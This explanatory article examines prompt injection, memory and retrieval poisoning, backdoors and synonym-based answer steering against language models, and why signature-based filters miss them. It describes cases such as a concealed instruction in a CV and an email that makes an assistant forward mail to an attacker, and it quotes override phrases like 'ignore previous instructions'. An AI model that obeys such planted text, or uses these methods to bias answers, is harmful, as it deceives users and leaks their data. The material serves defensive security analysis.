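# Generative Manipulation and Latent Exploits: Attacks on Language Models That Signature-Based Security Tools Miss

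## What generative manipulation and latent exploits are

Generative manipulation and latent exploits are two classes of attack on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and many search, office and coding assistants. In generative manipulation, an attacker steers a model's output toward harmful or biased content without any single output looking like an attack. A latent exploit is an instruction or trigger hidden in harmless-looking material that stays inactive until a model processes the material under the right conditions. Both are hard to catch for security tools that search traffic and files for signatures, stored patterns such as a file hash, a string of bytes or a rule. Those tools work when attacks share a pattern, harmless material rarely contains that pattern, the tool inspects the same data the target receives, and the attack is already present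 at inspection.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has converted into numbers. Given a sequence of tokens *x*, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. An answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ therefore has the probability

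P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

These probabilities depend on the sequence *x* and on the model's parameters, the many numbers inside the network that an algorithm adjusts during training on very large amounts of text. In ordinary use, the parameters stay fixed and only *x* changes between requests. An attacker who wants different answers has to tamper with the training or get text into *x*. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, likewise divide attacks into those at training time and those at inference time, when the model is in use.

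In a finished product, several parties contribute to *x*. The whole sequence is called the context window. It usually opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company that built the application and which the user normally does not see. The user's text follows. Many products add documents by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds passages relevant to the question and places them in the context window before the model answers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that this lets an operator change what a model "knows" without retraining it. Some assistants also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations that the software copies into later ones.

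An agent is a model connected to tools. Software around the model prompts it, reads a requested action from its output (send this email, run this search), carries out the action, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. A change in the model's output can therefore have effects outside the software, such as a different email being sent.

The system prompt, the question, the retrieved page and the memory note all end up in one sequence, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that inside the model there is only ever a next token. Developers can mark the untrusted parts or train a model to prioritize the system prompt, but he regards these measures as attempts to impose a distinction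 between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. Kirschenbaum (2026), in *In the AI Era, Language is Now an Attack Surface*, compares the situation with the American telephone network around 1970, which carried voices and switching commands on the same lines. A toy whistle that produced a 2600-hertz tone was enough to get operator privileges on that network, and any sentence might work the same way on a language model.

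### An effect and a carrier

Generative manipulation is defined by its effect. Vassilev and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers made systems summarise sources incorrectly, answer with information the attacker chose, or leave out certain sources. A summary with one source missing reads like any other, so to notice the problem, a reader would have to know what the model would otherwise have written or compare many answers.

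The methods can vary widely. An attacker can publish text that a retrieval system will pick up. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, calls this "retrieval content crafting". The attacker can also manipulate the parts of an answer that make it look reliable. For instance, a citation may correctly point to a document that the attacker wrote. The manipulator can also be an insider. According to Promptfoo's *LLM Hidden Intentions Undetectable*, a system prompt alone can give a model a covert commercial agenda.

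A latent exploit is defined by what carries it, regardless of the attacker's goal. David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each applicant's CV. One applicant has added an instruction to approve the CV, invisible to human readers but not to the model. This is a prompt injection, which is untrusted text that a model treats as an instruction. It is indirect because it arrives in material the model processes rather than from the user. The hidden text does nothing when the CV is stored on a disk or opened in a word processor, and has an effect only when a model takes it in as part of its context.

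Some latent exploits also need a trigger. MITRE has a separate entry for "triggered" injections, which activate only after a user action or an event in the victim's environment. It gives incoming emails and newly added documents as examples of what can start an agent. An attacker can also train a trigger into the model itself. This is called a backdoor, and it makes the model behave differently when a particular phrase appears. Li and Fung note that the model's behaviour on normal inputs stays unchanged.

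Since one definition concerns the result and the other the packaging, an attack can meet both, or only one of them.

| | Harmless-looking material hides an instruction or trigger | Nothing is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers drift toward harmful or biased content, each looking acceptable** | Both classes: an entry planted in an assistant's memory makes it favour one supplier in later recommendations | Generative manipulation only: a slanted but openly readable product comparison, written so that a retrieval system will fetch it |
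| **No such drift** | Latent exploit only: a concealed instruction in an email makes an assistant forward the user's mail to a stranger, while its summary of the email stays accurate | Neither class: a user openly tells a chatbot to drop its rules, and it writes something it should have refused |

The memory entry belongs to both because the attacker needs concealment to plant it and bias to benefit from it. According to MITRE, an assistant saves memories during normal conversation, so an attacker can inject an instruction to save one, and the saved entry may then promote the attacker's agenda in later sessions.

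The email case, an example from Vassilev and colleagues, is theft. An injected prompt directs a model inside an email program to forward certain messages to an attacker's inbox. Everything the user reads may be true and balanced, so a defender who checked only the model's answers for slant would miss the attack. A search for concealed instructions would find nothing in the product comparison, because it contains only claims that the model repeats.

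An open request to drop the rules is a jailbreak, an attempt to get past the restrictions on what a model may produce. Its output can be harmful, but anyone who reads it can see the harm, so a jailbreak falls outside generative manipulation. A jailbreak spread over many innocent-looking messages is a borderline case, because it resembles generative manipulation at least until the final answer.

### The nearest official categories

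"Generative manipulation" and "latent exploits" are descriptive labels, not standard categories, so a reader who wants to look up the underlying techniques will need other terms. The most widely used list is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the headings in order, from prompt injection to improper output handling, and neither label is among them. Neither label appears in the NIST taxonomy's index of attacks, and the closest techniques in ATLAS have other names.

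| Class | OWASP Top 10 (2026) | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | MITRE ATLAS (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative manipulation | Misinformation (LLM07); Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) | Misaligned Outputs (NISTAML.027) | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066); LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067) |
| Latent exploit | Prompt Injection (LLM01); Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) | Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015); Backdoor Poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Indirect and Triggered Prompt Injection (AML.T0051.001 and .002); RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070); Memory (AML.T0080.000) |

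Generative manipulation and latent exploits match OWASP's categories only loosely. "Misinformation" describes a kind of output, whether or not anyone caused it on purpose. Prompt injection is broader than the latent exploit because it also covers a user who types a hostile instruction directly. It is also narrower in one respect, because planting a backdoor through training involves no injected prompt. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP has widened its prompt injection entry, the first on the list, to include injections that persist in memory, so it now covers planted memory entries. OWASP's separate list for agents also covers them, under an entry called "Memory and Context Poisoning", according to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*.

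The NIST index supports separating an attack's effect from its carrier. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker violates: the availability of a system, the integrity of its outputs, the privacy of its data, or the restrictions on its use. Indirect prompt injection appears under the first three, while misaligned outputs appear only under integrity. One carrier can therefore serve several ends, so knowing that a document contains a hidden instruction does not establish the instruction's purpose.

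A similar name appears in one place, the categories used by 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI models. Its "Content Manipulation" category, which it rates as high severity, covers both biased outputs and training text poisoned with a secret trigger phrase. The example it gives is a model that emits harmful code for a web page. The category mixes what an attack does with what carries it, which is reasonable for sorting incoming reports but less useful for working out which defence would have caught which attack.

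The lists also give some idea of how well established these attacks are. MITRE grades the evidence for each technique on a scale set out in its *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack) or on a realistic system, and "realized" that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. All the ATLAS entries in the table are graded "demonstrated", while direct prompt injection and jailbreaks are graded "realized". The evidence of real incidents is therefore stronger for the open attacks than for the concealed ones.

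OWASP's own material has a similar gap. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded cases. According to Invicti, this was the first edition for which OWASP analysed actual incidents, and the findings differed from the vote in places. The low count may mean that such attacks are rare, or that victims seldom notice them, as one would expect when the outputs look acceptable. A count of reported incidents cannot show which explanation is correct.

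### How they differ from an exploit against code

A conventional exploit depends on a flaw in a program. The textbook example is the buffer overflow, in which a program reserves a fixed amount of memory for an input, say 64 bytes, and copies the input in without checking its length. A longer input spills into the neighbouring memory. If that memory holds the address at which the processor should resume work, an attacker can overwrite the address and make the processor run instructions of their choice. A length check fixes the flaw, and the program then works as its author intended.

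The file opens correctly, the recruiter's software extracts the text correctly, and the model predicts a likely continuation of everything in its context window, which is its only function. The harm comes from the meaning of the words in the CV, which the system acts on, rather than from a missing length check. The same instruction would have worked in other wording or another language, so the attack doesn't depend on a particular string of bytes.

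David C grants that both attacks are related, since each gets data treated as an instruction. Engineers can address buffer overflows by enforcing the separation between data and instructions, and some processors now tag regions of memory by purpose, but a language model has no such separation to restore. David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged party can persuade to use its privileges on that party's behalf.

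A product that follows instructions in strangers' documents can fairly be called flawed, whatever its code looks like, and MITRE counts a "design vulnerability" among the weaknesses that an ordinary exploit may use. Saying that the software runs as designed doesn't mean that it is safe, only that it has no faulty line of code for a vendor to patch or a scanner to find.

These attacks can leave traditional indicators. An attacker may have to break into a document store by ordinary means before planting anything in it, and MITRE lists forms of concealment that leave marks in a file, such as text in the colour of its background and instructions in a standard encoding. A blog post from RSA Conference, a large security trade event, describes a leak with no code vulnerability or misconfigured access control, and claims that attacks of this kind leave no traditional indicators. That is too strong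 as a general rule, but it fits attacks that use plain, visible, well-written text much better.

### Manipulation, accidental bias and sycophancy

Language models also give skewed answers when nobody has attacked them. A model may favour a brand because its training text happened to praise that brand more often. It may also agree with whatever the user seems to believe. This tendency, known as sycophancy, can arise when developers train a model on ratings from people who prefer answers that agree with them. Neither counts as generative manipulation, which requires someone to have chosen the material to get the effect. Vassilev and colleagues likewise exclude failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy, from their taxonomy.

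The distinction is hard to apply. An assistant might recommend the same accounting package to every small business that asks because its training data is lopsided, because the users mentioned that they like the package, or because the vendor planted a page for the assistant to retrieve. The wording of the recommendation could be identical in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator has to examine the documents the system retrieved and the entries in its memory, and find out who wrote them.

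The causes can also combine. An attacker who plants a false note that the user prefers a certain vendor relies on the model's readiness to please, and needs no further instruction. Ordinary marketing can also resemble an attack. Companies write pages that they hope people will find and believe, and such pages nearly fit MITRE's description of retrieval content crafting, which covers content designed to be retrieved and to influence a user. An honest sales page differs from an attack in whether its claims are true and whether its author means to deceive, and a tool that inspects only the page can't determine either.

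## How signature-based tools detect attacks, and what they need

A signature can identify a single file or cover thousands of possible web requests. The broader it is, the more its author has to know about both the attacks and the harmless material around them.

### From file hashes to web application firewalls

A file hash is the narrowest signature. A hash function such as SHA-256 converts a file of any length into a 256-bit number, and changing one letter of the file gives an unrelated number. An antivirus company adds the hashes of malicious files to a list, and its customers' software hashes every new file and checks the result against that list. If hashes behave like random numbers, the chance that a harmless file matches one of *k* listed hashes is about *k*/2²⁵⁶. For a list of a billion hashes, that is about 1 in 10⁶⁸, so false alarms hardly ever happen. However, an attacker can avoid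 a match by changing a single byte, which gives the file a new hash.

A byte pattern describes only part of a file, so the rest can vary. Analysts often write such patterns for YARA, a tool for identifying and classifying malware. An invented rule might look like this:

```
rule Example_family
{
    strings:
        $header = { 4D 5A }
        $code   = { 8B 45 ?? 33 C1 }
        $text   = "invoice-sync-7731"
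    condition:
        $header at 0 and ($code or $text)
}
```

The header is the two bytes that Windows programs start with. The second string is a short piece of machine code, in which the question marks stand for any byte, and the third is a phrase the malware's author left in the program. The rule matches any Windows program that contains the code or the phrase, so it catches every variant that keeps at least one.

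An intrusion-detection system applies patterns to network traffic and adds conditions about where the traffic is going. In the format of Snort, a widely used system of this kind, a simple rule reads:

```
alert tcp any any -> $HOME_NET 80 (msg:"Request for flawed script"; content:"/old-admin.cgi"; sid:1000001;)
```

This rule raises an alarm when anyone sends the text `/old-admin.cgi` to port 80, the usual port for unencrypted web traffic, on the organisation's network. Networks split data into packets, so the system has to reassemble the packets before it searches them. Otherwise the name of the script could be split across two packets, and the rule would miss it. If the traffic is encrypted, the system has to be placed where it receives the decrypted data.

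A web application firewall checks each request before it reaches a website, often with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The expression `union\s+select` matches the words "union" and "select" with blank space between them. Both are commands in SQL, the language of most databases, and attackers combine them to extract data from tables they should not have access to. Browsers replace the space with a code such as `%20`, so the firewall must decode the request as the web server will. The rule would also block harmless text that contains the same words, such as a forum post about a union select committee.

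### The four conditions

All these tools apply the same test. Let *x* be an item on its way to a target, *v*(*x*) the form in which the tool inspects it, and *S* the set of strings that fit the signature. (For a file hash, *v*(*x*) is the hash itself.) The tool raises an alarm when *v*(*x*) contains a string from *S*. Two probabilities describe how well this works:

recall = P(*v*(*x*) contains a string from *S* | *x* is an attack)

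false positive rate = P(*v*(*x*) contains a string from *S* | *x* is harmless)

Recall should be close to 1 and the false positive rate close to 0.

A signature can achieve high recall only if the attacks share a pattern. Copies of one file are identical, and variants of a malware family may share a few bytes of code. Attacks on a flawed script must all request that script by name. Patterns that the target requires, like this one, are the most dependable because the attack fails without them.

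A rule produces few false positives only if its pattern is rare in harmless material, and rule writers can check this only against samples. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) describes a test that runs published rules on malware, fresh Windows installations and popular legitimate programs, and warns that even widely shared rules can be too broad. When the pattern is rare, a simple rule can work very well. In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025), a human-written rule for emails with JavaScript inside an SVG image file produced 276 hits, all malicious, presumably because legitimate senders have little reason to email a picture that contains program code.

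Rarity depends on where the tool operates. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) considers attackers who plant fake versions of the chat markers that separate speakers, so that a model analysing a program mistakes planted text for part of its own conversation. A regular expression for such markers works well in C code because strings in that format seldom occur there naturally. The study also notes that a model recognises markers with other brackets or labels and that no finite set of expressions covers them all, so the attacks have no dependable shared pattern for the rule to match.

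The tool must also interpret the data the same way as the target, which is why an intrusion-detection system reassembles packets and a firewall decodes requests. This is harder for prompt-injection filters because a language model can interpret many encodings and spellings. The rule engine in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) decodes seven common formats, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, and then checks four versions of every input against 93 regular expressions. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) takes similar steps before matching, and each step in either system undoes one known disguise.

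Finally, the attack has to be present in the item when the tool inspects it. Malware authors have long avoided detection by encrypting a program's harmful code or having the program download it later. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes an equivalent for language models. An attacker asks a chatbot to decode scrambled text and print the result, which is a script that runs in the user's browser. A filter on the incoming request finds no script because the model has not written it yet.

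Other security tools mostly help with this condition by inspecting at a different time or place. A sandbox opens a suspicious file on an isolated computer and records what it does, so encrypted malware has to unpack itself under observation. Endpoint monitoring records activity on users' computers, such as a word processor starting a command program. Data-loss prevention checks outgoing messages and uploads for sensitive material, such as 16-digit numbers that pass the payment-card checksum or passages from confidential files.

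These tools add less when the harm passes through a language model. A sandbox that opens a CV in a word processor will observe nothing, because a sentence hidden in the CV has no effect until a model processes it. Endpoint monitoring would record that the email assistant sent an email, which is normal activity for it. Data-loss prevention could still block a card number from being sent, whatever wording led the model to send it, but it would find no confidential data in a biased recommendation.

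### Why parameterised queries end SQL injection

SQL injection shows how defenders can sometimes do without signatures. Suppose an online shop looks up a customer's orders by inserting whatever the customer types into a ready-made query:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '[what the customer typed]'
```

The database uses the quotation marks to find where the customer's text begins and ends. If the text itself contains a quotation mark, the database treats it as the end of the address and reads what follows as part of the command. An attacker can then add a condition that is true of every order, and the shop displays the orders of all its customers.

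A firewall can block requests that resemble known attacks of this kind, but a parameterised query prevents the database from interpreting user input as SQL at all. The program first sends the database a template, `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`, and the database works out the structure of the command before it receives the customer's text. The program then sends the text separately, and the database uses it as a value in place of the `?`. If the text contains a quotation mark, the database treats it as a character to compare with the stored addresses. This protects against new attacks as well as known ones, but a program remains exposed if developers still build any of its commands from user input.

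David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of break-ins led to better default settings. In December 2025 he argued that prompt injection will probably not decline in the same way, because a model that only predicts the next token has nothing like the empty slot. In his example of the recruiter's system, nothing fixes the meaning of the recruiter's command before the applicant's text arrives.

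He writes that it is "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection. His argument is based on how current models work, so it does not rule out a future design with an enforceable boundary.

### The confused deputy

David C's phrase "inherently confusable deputy" adapts "confused deputy", a term from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. The article describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept statistics on its use. Customers could also name a file for its debugging information. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

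The compiler's permissions were correct and it followed its instructions, but it used its own authority to carry out a request from someone with less. The usual remedy is to make the program use the customer's permissions when it opens a file the customer names, so that the attempt to open the billing file fails.

In the recruiter's system, the applicant can't approve an application but the model can, so the applicant tries to get the model to do it. Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here. The compiler's programmers knew which file name came from the customer and could attach the customer's permissions to it. But when a model writes "approve", the recruiter's criteria and the applicant's sentences have both affected the probability of that word, so no one can tell which party requested it. David C therefore thinks developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood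 and impact of prompt injection.

### A phrase filter for CVs

Suppose the recruiter's developers add a rule that rejects any CV containing "ignore previous instructions". The rule would stop an applicant who copied that stock phrase from the internet, but David C warns against such filters because attackers can rephrase a request in unlimited ways. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* overstates his advice when it reports that such filters are "completely ineffective".

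An applicant can avoid all three words by politely asking the reader to set the earlier criteria aside and recommend an interview. The developers could lengthen the list, but even the 1,000 phrases made from ten verbs, ten adjectives and ten nouns would miss a request in another language or with a different sentence structure. They would also miss a sentence that contains no request, such as a false note that the candidate has already passed the first round. The model may act on any of these.

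The rule also rejects innocent people. A candidate for a security job might attach an article she wrote about prompt injection. The article quotes the phrase to explain it, and the filter cannot distinguish a quotation from a command. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) gives the related example of "Delete all previous output", which is normal in the manual for a disk utility but suspicious in the middle of a news report.

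The CV filter clearly meets only one of the four conditions, presence at inspection, because the whole attack is in the CV when it arrives. The attacks don't all share a pattern, and the pattern the filter does have is not rare in writing about security. Whether the filter checks the same text that the model receives depends on the software that extracts the text. A filter that checked only the visible page would miss white text on a white background.

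Much of what a phrase filter finds can be harmless discussion. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched for 3,721 phrases in a month of issues, comments and proposed changes on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. After removing text by project owners and AI review tools, the researchers read the remaining 123 matches and found that all but seven were false alarms. Of the 116 false alarms, 53 were ordinary English that happened to match, 29 were vulnerability reports or discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of software for detecting injections. Most of the rest were notices against AI, checklists and games.

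Unusually many people on GitHub write about software security, so the share of false alarms would probably be lower among nurses' CVs, for example. A search can also tolerate false alarms if people check the results. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched the open web for hidden instructions using 3,963 phrases, then manually reviewed every hit. A filter that rejects applications automatically does not include that review.

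### Measured detection rates

Pattern rules caught between 14% and 73% of injections in tests from four papers: Gakh and Bahsi's *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), Corll's *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), and the paper by Rai.

| Source | Rules | Attacks in the test | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corll | 75 regular expressions | 248 injections from public collections, in four languages | 14.1% |
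| Gakh and Bahsi | YARA rules of Vigil, an open-source detector | 11,000 successful attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt | 24.8% |
| Gakh and Bahsi | Phrase matching of Rebuff, another open-source detector | The same 11,000 attempts | 33% |
| Rai | A regular-expression filter | Attacks written by a language model and placed in retrieved documents | 68.8% |
| *Beyond Pattern Matching* | A detection engine that relies largely on regular expressions | 30 reworded injections in generated business documents | 73% |

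The spread depends a lot on how the test attacks were worded. Gakh and Bahsi built eleven groups of 1,000 samples, using different techniques and combinations of them. Vigil's rules cover requests to ignore earlier instructions. Three of the eleven groups contained such requests undisguised, so the researchers expected the rules to catch 27.3% of the samples. They caught fewer because some samples used the word "Disobey", which was not in the rules. Rebuff's phrase matching also missed "Disobey". It caught some samples in which digits and symbols replaced letters, but their scores were barely above the alarm threshold.

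*Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions* (Gakh, 2024) reports an earlier version of the experiment, with an even clearer result. Vigil's YARA rules caught every sample in the two groups with the plain phrase and none in the other six, or about 39% of the attacks overall. We can infer little about the rules from the fall to 24.8% in the later paper, because the two test sets contained different proportions of attacks with that phrase. An organisation can't predict how such rules would perform in its own systems without knowing what its attackers write.

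The higher figures have similar explanations. Rai used a language model to generate the attacks, and the dataset's design includes the stock phrase as one example of how to embed them, so a filter that searches for stock phrases had an advantage. He also built 120 pairs of documents in which the same sentence is harmless in one and hostile in the other. A keyword filter classified both documents correctly in only 17.5% of the pairs.

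*Beyond Pattern Matching* provides the best evidence for pattern rules, because its attacks were paraphrases. Its engine caught all 18 attacks that tried to extract data, change the model's role or misuse a tool. It caught three of the six that told the model to override its instructions, and one of the six that asked for the system prompt. An attack aimed at a particular action has to mention something related to it, which may give the rules more to match, whereas an instruction to disregard a rule can be worded in many ways. But with only six attacks of each type, all generated from templates, the difference may not hold elsewhere. The engine also combined regular expressions with a component that handles word substitutions. It flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents.

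Corll's result is the least favourable, but his reported precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) of 99.2% needs caution. If the rules caught 14.1% of the 248 attacks, they caught 35, and precision would be 100% with no false alarms and 97.2% with one. The two reported figures therefore can't both describe the 524 cases in his test, 276 of which were harmless. He also wrote both the rules and the classifier he compares them with. Still, tests of Vigil and Rebuff also found few false alarms and many missed attacks. Gakh reports no false alarms for Vigil's YARA rules, although the harmless samples were everyday requests to a document assistant, which rarely quote attacks.

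Some claims about the failure of conventional tools have less evidence behind them. McHugh and colleagues, who work for a company that sells protection for AI systems, state that web application firewalls struggle with malicious code generated by a model. The mechanism they describe is plausible, since many filters check what users send but trust what the application produces. However, they give no detection rate, so their claim should count as an assertion. The measured results cover only prompt injection, not generative manipulation by openly readable text.

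### When generated attacks share a pattern

Language models can write many versions of the same malicious program, and some security companies have concluded that signatures will soon be useless against malware. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues tested this claim in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (May 2026). They used Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, to write 200 working versions of a program that finds files, encrypts them and sends them to a server. Each of these three steps was a separate part of the program, and a fourth part connected them. For half of the versions, the model received only a description of what the code should do. For the other half, it also received a record of earlier versions and an instruction to write something different.

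The programs varied a great deal. The researchers represented each one as a tree of its grammatical elements, counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another, and divided by the size of the larger tree to get a distance between 0 and 1. Encryption parts written under the instruction to vary were 0.43 apart on average, and even the two most similar were 0.26 apart. For three of the four parts, a clustering algorithm of the kind analysts use to group related malware put about 90% of the samples in no group. Each complete program cost between $0.41 and $0.73.

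Yet very few signatures were enough. The researchers searched for short sequences of code that occurred in many versions. In each half of the experiment, a single sequence matched all 100 samples of the part that sends the files, and the same was true of the part that connects the program. The other parts needed three sequences at most. The model had changed how each part worked but kept the names the parts use to load and call one another, because the program would stop working if those names did not match.

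The finding is a reason not to assume that varied code has no shared pattern. It is limited evidence for signatures, however, because the researchers' setup fixed the names. An attacker could ask for different names or have the model write the program in one piece, and Hortea and colleagues expect the weakness to disappear in single-piece code. They also chose the sequences from the same samples they used to count matches. To avoid false alarms, they left out sequences made up entirely of the programming language's standard vocabulary, but this is a weaker check than running the signatures on a large collection of harmless programs.

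Two parts of a program must agree on exact names, which a signature can match. Injected text has no comparable fixed wording, because a sentence in a CV, for example, only has to be understandable to the model. An injection aimed at an agent may come closer if it has to name a specific tool or an address where the agent should send data.

Attacks also share patterns when attackers copy each other. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco uses YARA rules against prompt attacks built from a published template. An analyst writes a rule for the new template, tests it on a collection of legitimate prompts and releases it, which is much faster than retraining a machine-learning detector. The rule protects customers until attackers start to change the template. Swanda and colleagues treat such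 rules as a first response and say that pattern matching alone can't capture all the variations of language.

### Cohen's theorem

In *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984), Fred Cohen proved that no detector can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program is a virus. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a possibly changed copy of itself.

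The proof is by contradiction. Assume that a procedure *D* always finishes and always gives the right answer. Someone could then write a program *P* that runs *D* on *P* itself and does the opposite of what the answer implies:

- If *D* classifies *P* as a virus, *P* infects nothing and stops.
- If *D* classifies *P* as harmless, *P* infects another program.

*D* is wrong in both cases, so no procedure can be right about every program. The argument has the same structure as Alan Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop.

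Viruses can still be detected despite Cohen's theorem. A hash list can identify every exact copy of a known virus, and a procedure can catch every virus if it is allowed to flag some harmless programs. Antivirus software can also be useful even if it would misclassify programs that nobody has written. Only measurement can establish how often a detector will be wrong about the files people actually receive.

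It applies even less to prompt injection, because Cohen's definition concerns what a program does to other programs, whereas the same sentence in a CV may influence one model and have no effect on another. The CV filter fails simply because applicants can choose their own words.

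## Steering answers with ordinary-looking text

An attacker who only wants to bias an answer may not need a hidden instruction, because a synonym, a rule from the operator, a news article or an earlier message can each move the answer toward a brand or a political claim.

### How context changes a recommendation

From the context, a model computes a score *z*ᵢ for every token *i* in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities:

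P(*i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary. Most chatbots draw the next token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. At a very low temperature, they almost always pick the highest-scoring token.

Suppose a user asks for a laptop, and the answer begins with brand A 20% of the time, so the odds of A are 1 to 4. If a change in the context raises A's score by *d* and leaves the other scores alone, it multiplies these odds by e^(*d*/*T*). With *d* = 1 and *T* = 1, it multiplies them by 2.7, which raises A's probability to about 40%. The same change would take a brand from 1% to only 2.7%, and from 99% to 99.6%. Context therefore shifts an answer's probability most when that probability is not close to 0% or 100%.

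The first brand name also becomes part of the context for the rest of the answer. An answer that opens with brand A will probably go on to list A's advantages, so a small shift at one token can lead to a whole paragraph in A's favor. The same applies to a political view or the framing of a news event.

Small shifts are hard to detect even by comparing many answers. An investigator would need about 40 answers with the suspicious text and 40 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 of each.

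### Synonyms and product rankings

Many chatbots suggest questions to their users, and some services offer to improve a prompt before the user sends it. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025) studied what a dishonest supplier of such prompts could do. Their imagined attacker wants a model to mention a certain brand or idea more often, but can't change the model or its system prompt and must not make users suspicious.

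The researchers began with 524 ordinary prompts: 449 asked for recommendations in 77 product categories, and 75 concerned 11 societal topics, such as the most influential US president. They ran each prompt 1,000 times on six small open models (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen). As a baseline, they counted how often each brand or idea appeared in the first 64 tokens of the answers.

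Even honest paraphrases made a large difference. In the most extreme case, Gemma never mentioned the brand InstantPot for one wording of a request for a pressure cooker and always mentioned it for another. But the two requests emphasised different features, so a user might have expected somewhat different answers.

Lin and colleagues then replaced single words with synonyms, which changes the meaning less. They wrote their own dictionary because existing ones offered awkward substitutes, such as "raw" for "newest". A single prompt could have as many as 6,144 versions. Generating answers to all of them would have taken too long, so for each version they computed

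loss = −log P(the answer begins with a word from *W* | the prompt)

where *W* contains words for the target, such as "Apple" and "MacBook". They kept the version with the lowest loss. This calculation requires access to the model's probabilities, which is one reason they used open models.

The largest rise in how often a model mentioned a target was 78.3 percentage points, which the paper's summary reports as 78%. That is the maximum across 2,207 altered prompts on each of six models. For targets mentioned in 0.1% to 50% of baseline answers, the average rise was only 0.43 to 2.05 points for brands and 0.26 to 1.68 points for societal topics, depending on the model. The maximum matters because an attacker can test many prompts and publish only the best, but swapping synonyms in an arbitrary prompt will usually raise mentions only slightly.

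A small average gain might still be profitable. Lin and colleagues estimate that showing an advertisement 1,000 times on social media costs $4 to $10, and that finding one altered prompt costs at most about 1.2 cents. About three extra mentions would then cover the cost of the prompt. This assumes that a mention in an answer is worth as much as showing an advertisement once, which the study did not test.

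The researchers can only partly explain why some synonyms work so well. When a prompt asked for a "reliable" streaming service, the models almost always recommended Netflix, and online text often connects the two words. The researchers found no such association for many other successful prompts.

The researchers also tested whether people would notice the changes to the prompts. In an online study, 845 participants imagined they were shopping, read a suggested prompt and then read a model's answer to it. Half saw an original prompt and half an altered one. Across six products, the two groups' ratings of clarity, bias, satisfaction and similar qualities were statistically equivalent in 42 of 48 comparisons. Some of the exceptions favoured the altered version, but participants found the altered prompt for game consoles less clear.

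An attacker can also change the text about a product. *When LLMs Learn to Lie* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) describes how Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju at Harvard used an algorithm to find character sequences that raise a product's position in a model's recommendations. They tested thousands of sequences to see which affected the answers. The results look like gibberish to a person, so they are easier to spot than synonyms, and Lakkaraju suggests searching for passages with unusual patterns of characters. A list of known sequences would be less useful because the algorithm can produce new ones.

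Companies can pursue the same goal with readable text. The article mentions Profound, a start-up that helps brands improve how chatbots present them, partly by generating articles and social media posts that contain phrases meant to steer the models.

### Instructions from the operator

The company that runs a chatbot can bias it more directly through the system prompt. An instruction to praise the company's own travel insurance would apply to every conversation, and users would see only the answers. Companies also have legitimate reasons to write such instructions. A bank's assistant should probably discuss that bank's accounts, but this becomes manipulation when the assistant presents itself as impartial.

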